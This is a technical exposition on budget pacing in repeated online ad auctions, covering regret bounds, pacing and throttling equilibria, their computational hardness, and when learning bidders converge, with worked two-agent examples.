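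This is the spend-or-save dilemma, which comes from research on bandits with knapsacks. There, a learner repeatedly chooses among actions that each bring a reward and use up a limited resource, and must stop when the resource runs out. Bidding with a budget is a special case. Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins introduced the problem and gave an algorithm with vanishing regret for stochastic environments. Immorlica and colleagues then showed that no algorithm can guarantee vanishing regret against an adversary.

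*A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of that proof in which much milder differences are enough. The learner has enough budget to act in half of the rounds. Acting earns 0.5 in the first half and either 0 or 1 in the second. Even the best compromise, spending three quarters of the budget early, leaves a regret of T/16 in both cases. Balseiro and Gur proved a similar impossibility result for second-price auctions.

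Such an environment can arise even if nobody wants to harm the learner. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos show that a rival with its own budget can gain by spending heavily in one phase and sparingly in another. They note that this behavior resembles the adversary in Immorlica and colleagues' proof.

### Guarantees that hold against an adversary

One reply is to bound the ratio of the benchmark's reward to the algorithm's, instead of the difference between them. The largest value this ratio can take is the algorithm's competitive ratio. In the two-world example, the agent gets the best competitive ratio, 1.9, by spending 10/19 of its budget early, which secures about 53% of the best result in either world. The agent spends more than five times as much early as it would to minimise regret, because a loss of 45 is only 9% of the best result when that is 500, but 90% when it is 50.

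Fikioris, Kleinberg and colleagues report that Balseiro and Gur's adaptive pacing achieves the optimal competitive ratio against worst-case competition. Competitive ratios can be weak guarantees, however. For first-price auctions with values up to 1, Gaitonde and colleagues report T/B as the best known ratio against the best fixed multiplier. With a budget of B = 25 over T = 100 rounds, this guarantees the agent only a quarter of what it would have earned with that multiplier.

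Gaitonde and colleagues change the benchmark instead. In each round t, their perfect pacing sequence uses the shadow price μ*_t at which expected spending equals ρ, or zero if the agent would spend less than ρ even when bidding its full value. An agent following this sequence never saves money for later rounds, so the dilemma doesn't arise. In the two-world example, ignoring complications from ties, the sequence earns 25 in one world and 275 in the other. An agent that matched it would have zero regret against this benchmark but earn at most a little more than half of the best result. A perfect pacing sequence can even earn less than the best fixed multiplier, as it does in both worlds here.

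How well gradient pacing can follow the sequence depends on how much the sequence moves. Its path length is P = Σ |μ*_{t+1} − μ*_t|. With step size ε, regret against the sequence is at most of order

√( T · ( (P+1)/ε + εT ) )

With ε = 1/√T this is √(P+1) · T^(3/4), which vanishes relative to T as long as P grows more slowly than √T. If the agent knows P in advance, it can use a larger step and tolerate any P that grows more slowly than T. The environment may change abruptly, but not often. In the two-world example μ* moves only once, from 1 to either 0 or 19, so P stays the same however long the phases are.

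Later work by Braverman and colleagues lets the benchmark strategies depart somewhat from even spending. They measure the departure by the earth mover's distance, which adds up, over all rounds, the gap between two strategies' cumulative spending. With T = 100 rounds and a budget of 25, a strategy that spends its whole budget evenly over the first 50 rounds is 12.5 ahead of even spending at round 50, and its total distance is 625, or T²/16. Their algorithm's regret is of order √(T log F) + √D against the best of F strategies within distance D of a pattern that never spends more than ρ per round. The bound is useful only if D grows more slowly than T², which excludes strategies that spend everything in the first half.

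The result also covers a benchmark that divides time into windows of w rounds, gives each window its proportional share of the budget and plays the best fixed mix of actions in each. Regret against this benchmark is of order T/√w + √(wT), up to logarithmic factors. The first term is large for short windows, because the benchmark can change its mix often, and the second is large for long windows, because the benchmark can shift more spending within each window. At w = √T both terms equal T^(3/4), and no algorithm can do substantially better.

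Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning*, replace the sum with the largest gap in cumulative spending at any time, again called D. Suppose the budget covers half of the rounds, and one strategy buys in odd rounds and another in even rounds. Their cumulative spending never differs by more than one purchase, so D is about 1, although their earth mover's distance grows in proportion to T. For a learner that sees the reward and cost of every action after each round, the new algorithm has regret of order (D + √T)√(log F), which matches the lower bound up to a constant. If the learner knows the current rewards and costs before it acts, as bidders in sealed auctions rarely do, the √T term disappears and regret no longer depends on T.

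### Regret when all agents learn

An agent's rivals are usually learning too, so its environment is not stochastic. It is not arbitrary either, because pacing rules change bids only gradually. The path-length bound narrowly fails in this case, although it seems suited to it.

Suppose every rival uses gradient pacing with step size ε′. Each rival's shadow price then moves by at most order ε′ per round, and so does the agent's perfect shadow price μ*_t, so the path length P over T rounds is at most of order ε′T. If all agents use the standard step size of 1/√T, P can reach order √T, and the bound √(P+1) · T^(3/4) becomes T^(1/4) · T^(3/4) = T. This guarantees nothing, because regret can never exceed order T anyway. Changing the common step size to some other ε doesn't help, because P can be as large as εT. P/ε can therefore be of order T for every ε, which leaves the bound at least of order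 T.

An agent that learns faster than its rivals gets a regret guarantee. If its step size is T^(−0.5) and theirs is T^(−0.6), its regret bound is T^(0.95). The slower agents cannot keep up with the faster one, and their bound is T^(1.05), which is useless because it grows faster than T. Lucier and colleagues find the same problem when agents also have return constraints.

Regret can be low even when the upper bound on it is too large to be useful. The path length reaches √T only if prices keep drifting, and it stays small if the agents' multipliers settle quickly. On auction data from Bing, Gaitonde and colleagues measured regret growing more slowly than T^(3/5) when all agents learned at once. They left open whether some algorithm could guarantee vanishing regret for every agent.

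Yang and colleagues answered this in October 2026. They proved that no efficient algorithm can do so in all second-price markets, unless a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard, the PPAD-hard problems, turns out to be easy. Computing a Nash equilibrium is one of these problems. The proof starts from a lower bound on regret. If an agent's dual function has curvature of at least σ, then

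regret ≥ (σ/2) Σ (μ_t − m)² + μ*(B − total payments) − v̄

where m is the average of the agent's shadow prices μ_t, μ* is the best fixed shadow price in hindsight and v̄ is the highest possible value. An agent whose shadow price keeps swinging buys poor bargains when it is low and passes up better ones when it is high. Low regret within the budget therefore requires a nearly constant μ_t, and little money left over unless μ* is close to zero. If this held for every agent at once, anyone could read off from the bidding history a set of multipliers that nearly forms a pacing equilibrium. Finding even an approximate equilibrium of this kind is PPAD-hard, so an efficient algorithm that gave all agents low regret would also solve a hard problem efficiently.

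The theorem holds even if the platform sets all the multipliers centrally, as long as it does so before seeing the values. For any ε > 0, there are markets with n agents in which at least one agent's regret or overspending exceeds T/n^ε, up to a constant. The number of rounds T is polynomial in n, so this rules out any general guarantee of the form T^(1−ε), but not a weaker one such as T/log T. With exponentially many rounds, the agents could find an equilibrium by brute force and then stick to it. The benchmark is the best result in hindsight, so the theorem leaves open whether all agents could match their perfect pacing sequences.

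The low regret measured on Bing is compatible with a result about the hardest markets, but regret can also grow linearly in markets that are neither large nor contrived. Yang and colleagues simulated a market with three budgeted agents whose multipliers cycle, and every agent's regret grew in proportion to T even with a step size of order 1/√T. Gaitonde and colleagues also show that the allocation can be inefficient even when every agent has low regret.

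## Pacing equilibrium: the state in which no agent needs to adjust

The impossibility result of Yang and colleagues rests on the difficulty of finding a pacing equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, every agent's multiplier keeps its spending within budget, and no agent bids lower than its budget requires. If agents that pace their bids converge, they converge to a pacing equilibrium. How useful this equilibrium is for predicting outcomes depends on the payment rule. A first-price market has a single set of equilibrium multipliers, which a computer can find quickly. A second-price market can have several, and even a rough approximation of one is hard to compute in the worst case.

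### The four conditions

Suppose the same goods come up for sale in every round, for example one impression from each of several types of user. Agent i values good j at v_ij, bids α_i v_ij and has a budget of ρ_i per round. Write x_ij for the share of good j that agent i wins and p_j for the good's price, which is the highest bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest in a second-price auction. The definition in Chen and Li (2025), *Constant Inapproximability of Pacing Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions*, has four conditions:

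1. Only the highest bidders win. If x_ij > 0, then α_i v_ij is the highest bid on good j.
2. Every good with a positive bid sells in full, so its shares add up to 1.
3. Budgets hold: Σ_j x_ij p_j ≤ ρ_i for every agent i.
4. There is no unnecessary pacing. An agent that spends less than ρ_i has α_i = 1.

Shares between 0 and 1 occur only when agents tie. A share of 0.4 means the agent wins the good in 40% of rounds. If a type of user appears in only some rounds, the model multiplies every agent's value for that good by the fraction of rounds in which that type appears.

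Conditions 1 and 2 restate the auction rules. Conditions 3 and 4 describe a rest point of the pacing rule. With small steps, an agent's shadow price μ stays constant on average when either the agent's average payment equals ρ, or μ is zero and the agent pays less than ρ. A shadow price of zero means a multiplier of 1, so these are the two cases that conditions 3 and 4 allow. Conversely, any state in which all shadow prices stay constant on average is a pacing equilibrium, unless one of them is at the upper limit μ̄.

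Individual payments vary, so a learning agent's multiplier keeps moving slightly around the rest point. *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* (Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues, 2019) points out that this movement can also produce the shares. An agent whose bid moves between just above and just below a rival's bid wins the good some of the time.

### Two goods, three equilibria

Agents A and B compete for two goods in second-price auctions. A values the goods at 10 and 2, B values them at 2 and 10, and each has a budget of 1 per round. This market has three pacing equilibria.

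| Multipliers (A, B) | Good 1 | Good 2 | Value won by A | Value won by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2) | A pays 1 | B pays 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| (5/6, 1/6) | A pays 1/3 | A pays 2/3 for 40%, B pays 1 for 60% | 10.8 | 6 | 16.8 |
| (1/6, 5/6) | B pays 2/3 for 40%, A pays 1 for 60% | B pays 1/3 | 6 | 10.8 | 16.8 |

With multipliers of 1/2, A bids 5 and 1 while B bids 1 and 5. Each agent wins the good it values more and pays the other's bid of 1, which uses up its budget.

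With multipliers (5/6, 1/6), A bids 25/3 on good 1 and 5/3 on good 2, while B bids 1/3 and 5/3. A wins good 1 for 1/3, and the agents tie for good 2 at a price of 5/3. A has 2/3 left, which buys 40% of good 2, and B's budget of 1 buys the other 60%. Both agents again spend 1, so all four conditions hold. Exchanging the agents' roles gives the equilibrium at (1/6, 5/6).

The unequal equilibria sustain themselves. A's high bid on good 2 raises the price B pays there from 1 to 1.67, so B can't afford the whole good and has to keep its multiplier low. B's low multiplier makes good 1 cheap for A, and A uses the savings to compete for good 2. Total value falls by 3.2 because A wins 40% of a good that is worth 8 more to B. The seller earns 2 in every case.

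There are no other equilibria. If the agents don't tie, each wins its favourite good, so A pays 2α_B and B pays 2α_A. Neither multiplier can exceed 1/2, because the rival would then overspend. Neither can be lower, because the rival would then have money left and would need a multiplier of 1, which is above the 1/2 limit. If they tie for good 2, then α_A = 5α_B and their payments total 12α_B. If α_A were 1, that total would be 2.4, more than the two budgets together, so both multipliers are below 1 and both agents spend everything. So 12α_B = 2 and α_B = 1/6. The same argument covers a tie for good 1.

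### When the equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium

Conitzer and colleagues prove that in second-price auctions, each utility-maximising agent's equilibrium multiplier is a best response to the others' multipliers. An agent with a multiplier of 1 bids its value, which is optimal in a second-price auction. An agent with a lower multiplier has spent its whole budget. If it lowered its multiplier further, it could only lose goods that cost less than they are worth to it. If it raised its multiplier, it could win more only by exceeding its budget, which carries an infinite penalty in the model. Choosing a separate bid for each good wouldn't help either.

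The last claim holds only if an agent can choose its share of a tied good. Suppose an agent has a budget of 1/2 and values two goods at 1 and 1/2, while the rival bids are 1/2 and 1/8. To win any of the first good, it needs a multiplier of at least 1/2, and it then wins the second good too. Both goods in full would cost 5/8, which exceeds its budget. With a multiplier of exactly 1/2, it ties for the first good. If it can take three quarters of that good and all of the second, it pays exactly 1/2 and gets a utility of 3/4. If the auctioneer might give it the whole tied good, it has to keep its multiplier below 1/2, so it wins only the second good and gets a utility of 3/8.

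A pacing equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium only if agents also can't profit by exhausting a rival's budget. In the two-good market with multipliers of 1/2, A can profit this way if B keeps its multiplier fixed and drops out once its budget for the whole campaign is gone. If A raises its multiplier to 0.9, it still wins good 1 for 1, but B now pays 1.8 for good 2 and runs out after 56% of the rounds. A then gets both goods for nothing, so its average utility per round rises from 9 to about 10.3. Conitzer and colleagues obtain the Nash property by assuming that a rival pushed over its budget stays in the auctions.

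A Nash equilibrium of this game need not be a pacing equilibrium. With multipliers of 0.3 in the same market, each agent wins its favourite good for 0.6, and the other good would cost it 3, more than the 2 it is worth, so neither agent can gain by changing its bids. But both are underspending, so the pacing rule would raise their multipliers.

### First-price auctions: one equilibrium and a program that computes it

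In a first-price auction, a higher rival bid can take goods away from an agent but can't raise the price of the goods the agent still wins. *Pacing Equilibrium in First-Price Auction Markets* (Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues, 2018) uses this to prove that the equilibrium multipliers are unique.

A set of multipliers is affordable if no agent overspends. If two affordable sets are combined by giving each agent the higher of its two multipliers, each agent bids as it did in one of the original sets, against rivals that bid at least as much as they did there. It wins no more than before at the same prices, so the combined set is also affordable. There is therefore a largest affordable set, in which every agent's multiplier is at least as high as in any other. This set is an equilibrium. In any smaller affordable set, the agents whose multipliers are lower than in the largest set together win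 no more goods than they do there, and they pay less for them. At least one of these agents therefore has money left and a multiplier below 1, which violates condition 4.

This argument fails in second-price auctions. Combining (5/6, 1/6) and (1/6, 5/6) in the two-good market gives (5/6, 5/6), and each agent then pays 5/3, which exceeds its budget of 1. With first-price payments, the same market has only one equilibrium, at (1/10, 1/10). Each agent bids 1 for its favourite good and wins it, for a total value of 20.

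The first-price equilibrium also solves an optimisation problem:

maximise Σ_i (ρ_i log u_i − δ_i)

subject to

- u_i ≤ Σ_j v_ij x_ij + δ_i for every agent i
- Σ_i x_ij ≤ 1 for every good j
- x_ij ≥ 0 and δ_i ≥ 0

Here δ_i is the money that agent i keeps in each round, and u_i is the value it wins plus that money. This is a version of the Eisenberg–Gale program, which economists use to compute prices in markets where buyers have fixed budgets.

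The derivative of log u_i is 1/u_i, so one more unit of value for agent i raises the objective by ρ_i/u_i. This ratio is the agent's multiplier α_i. Giving agent i a small extra share of good j therefore adds α_i v_ij to the objective per unit of the good. The optimum gives each good to the agent with the highest α_i v_ij, as an auction with paced bids would. The price p_j is the amount by which one more unit of good j would raise the objective, and it equals the winning bid.

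Keeping one more unit of money adds α_i to the objective through u_i and subtracts 1 through δ_i. At the optimum, α_i is therefore at most 1, and δ_i is positive only if α_i = 1, which is condition 4. The agent's payments come to

α_i Σ_j v_ij x_ij = α_i (u_i − δ_i) = ρ_i − δ_i

so the budget holds, and δ_i is what remains of it.

In the two-good market, u is 10 for each agent, so α = 1/10 and no budget is left over. If each agent had a budget of 12, it would bid its full value, pay 10 and keep 2, so u would be 12 and α would be 12/12 = 1.

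The program is convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best overall. Standard methods can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the market's size. Conitzer and colleagues solved it in under 2 milliseconds in test markets with up to 8 agents and 14 goods.

At the equilibrium prices, every agent receives a bundle it would have chosen given its budget. The bids are still not a Nash equilibrium for utility maximisers, because an agent in a first-price auction can lower its own price. In the two-good market, A pays 1 for good 1 although B bids only 0.2. A could cut its multiplier to just above 0.02, keep the good and save almost 0.8. The equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium for value maximisers restricted to a single multiplier of at most 1, because they gain nothing from saving money and a higher multiplier would exceed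 their budget. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (Caragiannis, Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) uses this interpretation.

Conitzer and colleagues measured in simulations how much utility an agent could gain by deviating. With six or more agents, switching to a different multiplier usually gained almost nothing, while choosing every bid separately sometimes gained a lot. Nearly all agents in these markets were short of budget. When they doubled the budgets, agents with more money to spare tended to gain more by deviating.

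The equilibrium also yields the highest revenue of any affordable set of multipliers. Raising one agent's budget never lowers revenue, and raises it by at most the amount added. But raising an agent's value for a good can lower revenue. In one example, an agent with a budget of 10 values two goods at 10 and 5, and a rival with a budget of 5 values only the second good, also at 5. Revenue is 15. If the first agent's value for the second good rises to 10, it has to halve its multiplier. It then buys both goods for 5 each, and revenue falls to 10. Caragiannis and colleagues show that equilibrium revenue is always at least half of what a seller could earn by charging each buyer a different price for the same good.

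### Second-price auctions: existence without uniqueness

A second-price market always has at least one pacing equilibrium, but the proof is harder because an agent's payoff jumps when its bid overtakes a rival's and when its spending exceeds its budget. Conitzer and colleagues first smooth out these jumps. In the smoothed game, agents whose bids are within ε of the highest share the good, overspending brings a steep but finite penalty, and higher bids earn a small bonus. This game has a Nash equilibrium by a classical theorem. As ε shrinks to zero, a sequence of such equilibria approaches a pacing equilibrium of the original market.

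Revenue can differ greatly between equilibria of the same market, although it was the same in all three equilibria of the two-good market. Conitzer and colleagues construct a four-good market in which revenue is 102 in one equilibrium and 3 in another. One agent's losing bid on the fourth good sets the price that a rich rival pays, and that bid is 100 when the agent's multiplier is 1 but only 1 when the multiplier is 0.01. Even when the equilibrium is unique, a small change in a budget can greatly change revenue. In another example, cutting one agent's budget from 1.01 to 0.99 reduces revenue from 101 to at most 2.

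It is less clear how often multiple equilibria matter in practice. Conitzer and colleagues found them only very rarely across several families of random markets, but those markets had at most 10 agents and 14 goods because the exact method used to search for equilibria doesn't scale to real auctions.

To steer its agents to the equilibrium with the highest revenue or total value, a platform would have to solve an NP-hard problem, as Conitzer and colleagues prove. Their proof uses small groups of agents and goods. In each group, as in the two-good market, either of two agents can have the high multiplier, and which one does determines whether a variable is true or false. Additional agents encode a logical formula. Revenue or total value can reach a chosen target only if some choice of equilibrium in each group makes the formula true, and deciding whether a formula can be made true is a standard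 NP-complete problem.

### Why even one second-price equilibrium is hard to find

NP-hardness concerns the choice among equilibria, but finding any equilibrium is a different kind of problem because one always exists. Computer scientists classify many such problems under PPAD, where a solution is guaranteed by an argument about paths in a network of arrows. Every point in the network has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so a path that starts at a known point with no arrow in must end somewhere, and its end is a solution. A computer can find the end by following the arrows, but there may be exponentially many of them, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to this class and a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class.

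*The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions* showed that finding a pacing equilibrium is PPAD-complete. The proof uses goods that one agent values far more than another does. The first agent always wins such a good, but the second agent's multiplier sets the price, so the winner's budget forces it to adjust its own multiplier in response. In the two-good market at (1/2, 1/2), B's multiplier alone determines what A pays.

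Chen and Li use this effect to build logic gates out of agents. Suppose a multiplier of 1/2 stands for 0 and a multiplier of 1 stands for 1. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, needs an input agent, an output agent with a budget of 100.7, a rich agent and two goods:

- The rich agent values the first good at 100 and always bids that much. The output agent values it at 200. If its multiplier were below 1/2, it would win too little to use up its budget, so its multiplier is at least 1/2. Above 1/2 it wins the whole good and pays 100, and at exactly 1/2 it ties and can take any share.
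- The input agent values the second good at 1 and the output agent values it at 1,000. The output agent always wins it and pays the input agent's multiplier.

If the input is 0, the output agent pays at most 100 + 0.5. It has at least 0.2 left unspent, so condition 4 requires its multiplier to be 1. If the input is 1, any multiplier above 1/2 would make the output agent pay 101, which exceeds its budget. It therefore has a multiplier of 1/2 and receives 99.7% of the first good. Connecting gates like this one produces a market whose equilibria give solutions to a PPAD-complete problem about circuits with loops.

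Approximate equilibria are also hard to find. In a γ-approximate equilibrium, condition 4 applies only to agents that leave more than a fraction γ of their budget unspent. The gate above works only for γ below about 0.002, but by using different numbers in it, Chen and Li prove PPAD-hardness for every constant γ below 1/3, even if each agent bids on at most four goods. In August 2026, *Tight Inapproximability of Pacing and Throttling Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions* extended this to every constant γ below 1. The problem therefore stays hard even if agents may leave 99% of their budgets unspent without raising their bids, and even if only two agents want each good. At γ = 1, condition 4 applies to no agent and the problem is trivial.

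Like Yang and colleagues' theorem, these results also limit learning, because a rule that brought the agents close to equilibrium within a polynomial number of rounds in every market would solve a PPAD-complete problem quickly. But the results concern the worst case, and equilibria can be easy to compute in simple markets. *Pacing Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions with Few Goods* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed number of goods. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (Shimizu, 2026) reports that there is also one for any fixed number of agents.

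### Throttling equilibria

Throttling also has an equilibrium, which Chen and colleagues define by two conditions: no agent's expected payment exceeds its budget, and any agent whose expected payment is below its budget takes part with probability θ_i = 1.

In the two-good market with second-price payments, suppose both agents bid their full values. When both take part, A wins good 1 and pays 2. When B is absent, A wins both goods for free. A's expected payment is therefore 2θ_Aθ_B, and so is B's. Every pair of participation probabilities with θ_Aθ_B = 1/2 is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. Their total values range from about 15, when the probabilities are equal, to 16, when one agent always takes part. All of these totals are lower than those in the pacing equilibria.

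With first-price payments, the throttling equilibrium is unique for nearly the same reason as the pacing equilibrium. In the two-good market, both probabilities solve 10θ + 2θ(1 − θ) = 1, so θ is about 0.085. The exact solution, 3 − √34/2, is irrational even though every value and budget is a whole number.

| Payment rule and method | Equilibria | Finding one |
|---|---|---|
| First-price pacing | Unique multipliers | Polynomial time |
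| First-price throttling | Unique probabilities, sometimes irrational | Polynomial time for an approximation |
| Second-price pacing | At least one, sometimes several | PPAD-complete, even for an approximation |
| Second-price throttling | At least one, sometimes infinitely many, sometimes all irrational | PPAD-complete for an approximation, FIXP-complete exactly |

Chen and colleagues also prove that finding the second-price throttling equilibrium with the highest revenue is NP-hard. If at most two agents bid on each good, a simple algorithm finds an approximate throttling equilibrium in polynomial time, while finding a pacing equilibrium is still PPAD-hard.

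FIXP is the counterpart of PPAD for exact solutions that may be irrational. It includes the problem of finding an exact Nash equilibrium in a three-player game. Shimizu proved in November 2026 that exact second-price throttling and exact pacing under a return-on-spend constraint are both as hard as any problem in FIXP. In this pacing model, agents must win at least as much value as they pay and may raise their bids above their values up to a fixed cap.

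### Large markets

In 2015 Balseiro, Besbes and Weintraub proposed a simpler model for very large markets, the fluid mean-field equilibrium. Each agent treats rival bids as draws from a fixed distribution and needs to meet its budget only in expectation. In equilibrium, the agents' own bids produce this distribution. Each agent then needs only one shadow price and doesn't have to track individual rivals. The approximation becomes more accurate as each agent faces more competitors and as those competitors change from auction to auction.

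Afiouni and Kroer use a related fluid model with a fixed number of agents. It replaces the list of goods with a continuum of impressions, so that ties for the highest bid at a positive price make up a negligible share of the market. Agent i's spending S_i then depends only on the multipliers, and the four conditions reduce to

S_i(α) ≤ ρ_i, with equality whenever α_i < 1.

An agent's best response is the largest multiplier, up to 1, that keeps its spending within its budget. If every agent's spending rises with its own multiplier wherever its budget binds, the pacing equilibria are exactly the states in which every agent uses its best response.

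The fluid model removes the need for tie-breaking. Suppose the values in the two-good market vary slightly from one user to the next. Near the multipliers (5/6, 1/6), A then wins the good-2 impressions for which its value is slightly higher than usual relative to B's, and the 40–60 split follows from the bids. All three equilibria still exist, at slightly different multipliers, so the model does not make the equilibrium unique.

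### Beyond single-item auctions

Platforms often sell several ad slots at once or restrict which ads may appear together. *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* (Afiouni and Kroer, 2026) examines which properties of first-price pacing carry over to such settings. For example, when a page has several ranked slots, an agent may already no longer receive the bundle it would have chosen at the equilibrium prices.

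Uniqueness and fast computation also extend to any mechanism in which the platform picks the feasible allocation with the highest total of paced bids and charges each agent its paced bid for what it receives, provided the set of feasible allocations is convex and values satisfy a similar condition. The Eisenberg–Gale program still works, with the limit of one unit per good replaced by the platform's own constraints. *Computing Multi-Slot First-Price Pacing Equilibria at Scale via Entropic Smoothing* (2026) applies it to pages with K slots, where the agents' shares of a page may add up to K but no agent can take more than one slot.

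For mechanisms outside this class, Afiouni and Kroer assume that an agent's payment does not fall when its rivals lower their bids and its own bid stays the same. First-price auctions satisfy this condition, as do all-pay auctions, in which losers also pay their bids. Under this condition, an equilibrium exists with a suitable tie-breaking rule. With some further assumptions, the largest affordable set of multipliers is again the only equilibrium. Second-price auctions violate the condition because an agent that keeps winning a good pays less when the runner-up lowers its bid.

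## Conditions under which learning converges

Whether learning agents ever reach a pacing equilibrium depends on the payment rule, on how closely the agents compete, and on which quantity has to converge. There are three candidates:

- **Last-round multipliers.** After enough rounds, every agent's current multiplier is at or near its equilibrium value and stays there.
- **Time averages.** The average of each agent's multiplier over all rounds approaches the equilibrium value, while the current multiplier may keep swinging.
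- **Spending.** Each agent's average payment approaches its target ρ, or stays below it while the agent bids its full value.

Convergence of spending is the easiest kind to achieve and the least informative, because agents can spend almost exactly on target while their multipliers cycle forever. With gradient pacing, as long as μ isn't clipped, the identity linking payments to changes in μ implies that the average payment over n rounds differs from ρ by at most μ̄/(εn). With μ̄ = 3 and ε = 0.001, the gap over a million rounds is at most 0.003.

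### First-price auctions with perturbed bids

Borgs and colleagues gave an early convergence proof for agents that pace against each other with the daily rule, which raises or lowers each multiplier by a factor of e^ε. They begin with an example in which the rule fails. Two advertisers compete in first-price auctions for 1,000 impressions a day. Each values an impression at $1 and has a daily budget of $500. In equilibrium, both bid $1 and each wins half the impressions.

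Suppose instead that one bids slightly more than $0.50 and the other exactly $0.50. The higher bidder wins nearly every auction and runs out of money just before the end of the day, so it lowers its bid. The other has money left and raises its bid. They swap roles the next day and every day after that. With ε = 0.01, each advertiser's spending alternates between $500 and about $5, so on average it spends about half its budget. The average bid stays near $0.50. None of the three quantities approaches its equilibrium value.

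The remedy is to add noise to the auction. Before each auction, the auctioneer multiplies every bid by a separate random factor between e^(−δ) and 1. The bidder with the highest perturbed bid wins and pays its original bid. With δ = 0.1, the noise lowers a bid by at most 9.5%, which is enough for two bidders with nearly equal bids to share the impressions. Neither advertiser in the example now runs out of budget early, so both raise their bids to about $1, and revenue doubles.

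The proof concerns the agent that runs out of money first. Suppose it also ran out the day before, so it has just lowered its multiplier by a factor of e^ε. If every rival had done the same, the agent would win the same impressions for less, and its spending rate would fall by that factor. Rivals that lowered their bids by less, or raised them, can only take impressions away from it, which reduces its spending further. Its money therefore lasts longer than the day before. Over successive days, the earliest time at which any agent runs out moves towards the end of the day.

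For any tolerance, say 10%, there is a step size and a starting day after which every agent's money lasts for at least 90% of each day, and every agent either spends at least 90% of its daily budget or has a multiplier of at least 0.9. Last-round convergence is only to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, because the daily rule keeps making small moves. As the tolerance and δ shrink to zero, prices converge to the unique first-price equilibrium prices.

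For the two advertisers, with δ = 0.1 and a tolerance of 10%, the proof requires ε to be about 0.0006, and the guarantee begins only after some 2,000 days. The method works faster in simulation, where bids that start at $0.20 take about 160 days to climb to $1 with ε = 0.01.

The proof doesn't extend to second-price auctions, because a rival's higher bid in those auctions also raises the price the agent pays for the impressions it keeps. Borgs and colleagues conjectured that perturbed second-price auctions converge too. They tested both formats on 150 random markets with ten advertisers each, and the perturbed versions converged clearly more often than the unperturbed ones.

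In their work on abstract mechanisms, Afiouni and Kroer extend these daily dynamics to other mechanisms with perturbed bids, provided that payments respond strongly enough when all bids rise together. Under a weaker condition, they prove that the time-averaged multipliers produced by multiplicative weights approximately satisfy the equilibrium conditions, but the current multipliers may never converge.

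### Strong monotonicity in second-price auctions

For second-price auctions, Balseiro and Gur proved in *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets* that the multipliers converge when all agents use adaptive pacing. Their main assumption concerns expected payments. Let Z_i(μ) be agent i's expected payment per round when the agents' shadow prices are μ = (μ₁, …, μ_n). Payments are strongly monotone if there is a number λ > 0 such that, for any two sets of shadow prices μ and μ′,

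Σ_i (μ_i − μ′_i)(Z_i(μ′) − Z_i(μ)) ≥ λ Σ_i (μ_i − μ′_i)²

For a single agent, the convergence condition means that raising the shadow price always reduces spending, at or above a minimum rate. For several agents, it means that the effects of their own shadow prices outweigh any harmful effects the agents have on one another.

Now let E_t be the expected squared distance between the shadow prices in round t and their equilibrium values. Expanding the square in the gradient update gives

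E_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 2λε) E_t + ε²G²

where G² is an upper bound on the squared spending errors, added up over agents. Each step removes a fixed fraction of the old error and adds a little noise. The two balance when E_t is about εG²/(2λ), so the shadow prices end up within a distance of order √ε from equilibrium. With ε = 1/√T and a million rounds, √ε is about 0.03.

A smaller step reduces this final error but takes more rounds to reach it. *Coordinated Dynamic Bidding in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Budgets* (2023) builds on the result and requires that ε tend to zero while Tε^(3/2) grows without limit. The first condition makes the final error vanish, and the second leaves more than enough rounds for the initial error to fade. The usual step of 1/√T satisfies both, since Tε^(3/2) is then T^(1/4).

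Balseiro and Gur also show that in markets with many auctions and many competitors, an agent gains almost nothing by abandoning pacing while everyone else keeps pacing. Pacing by everyone is therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

Strong monotonicity of payments implies a unique equilibrium, so it rules out markets like the two-good example with three equilibria. *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions* objects that the result needs both strong monotonicity and independent values across bidders, and calls both "unlikely to hold in practice". Values may not be independent, for instance, when two shoe shops both value a user who has just searched for running shoes.

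### Price effects and displacement effects

In November 2026, Afiouni and Kroer proved convergence under a condition on how agents compete. They use the fluid model, with its continuum of impressions, and assume that spending changes smoothly with the multipliers. They write β_i = log α_i, so that a small change in β_i is a percentage change in the agent's bids. Let S_i be agent i's spending per round. The matrix of spending responses has the entries

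J_ik = ∂S_i/∂β_k

If agent k raises its multiplier by 1%, agent i's spending changes by about 0.01 × J_ik.

In a second-price auction, a rival's higher bid affects an agent in two ways. The agent pays more for items it still wins if the rival is the runner-up. This is the price effect P_ik, which equals the amount agent i spends on items where k sets the price. The agent also loses some items on which it was only just ahead of k, and stops paying for them. This is the displacement effect D_ik, which depends on how much spending lies close to a tie between the two. The net response is

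J_ik = P_ik − D_ik for k ≠ i

Agent i's own multiplier affects its spending only through displacement. Raising it wins the agent items it was narrowly losing, but doesn't change the price of items it already wins. When i and k are nearly tied for an item, both would pay about the same price, so the spending i loses when k raises its bid equals the spending i would gain by raising its own. Therefore J_ii = Σ_k D_ik.

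Suppose an agent spends 100 per round and has two rivals, K and L.

| Rival | Price effect P | Displacement effect D | Net response P − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| L | 40 | 10 | 30 |

If K raises its multiplier by 1%, the agent loses items that cost it 0.45 and pays 0.60 more for the items it keeps. If the agent raises its own multiplier by 1%, it wins items costing 0.45 from K and 0.10 from L.

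Own-spend dominance requires that the agent's spending respond more to its own multiplier than to all rivals' multipliers together:

J_ii > Σ_{k≠i} |J_ik|

In the table, the own response is 55 and the rivals' responses add up to 45, so the condition holds.

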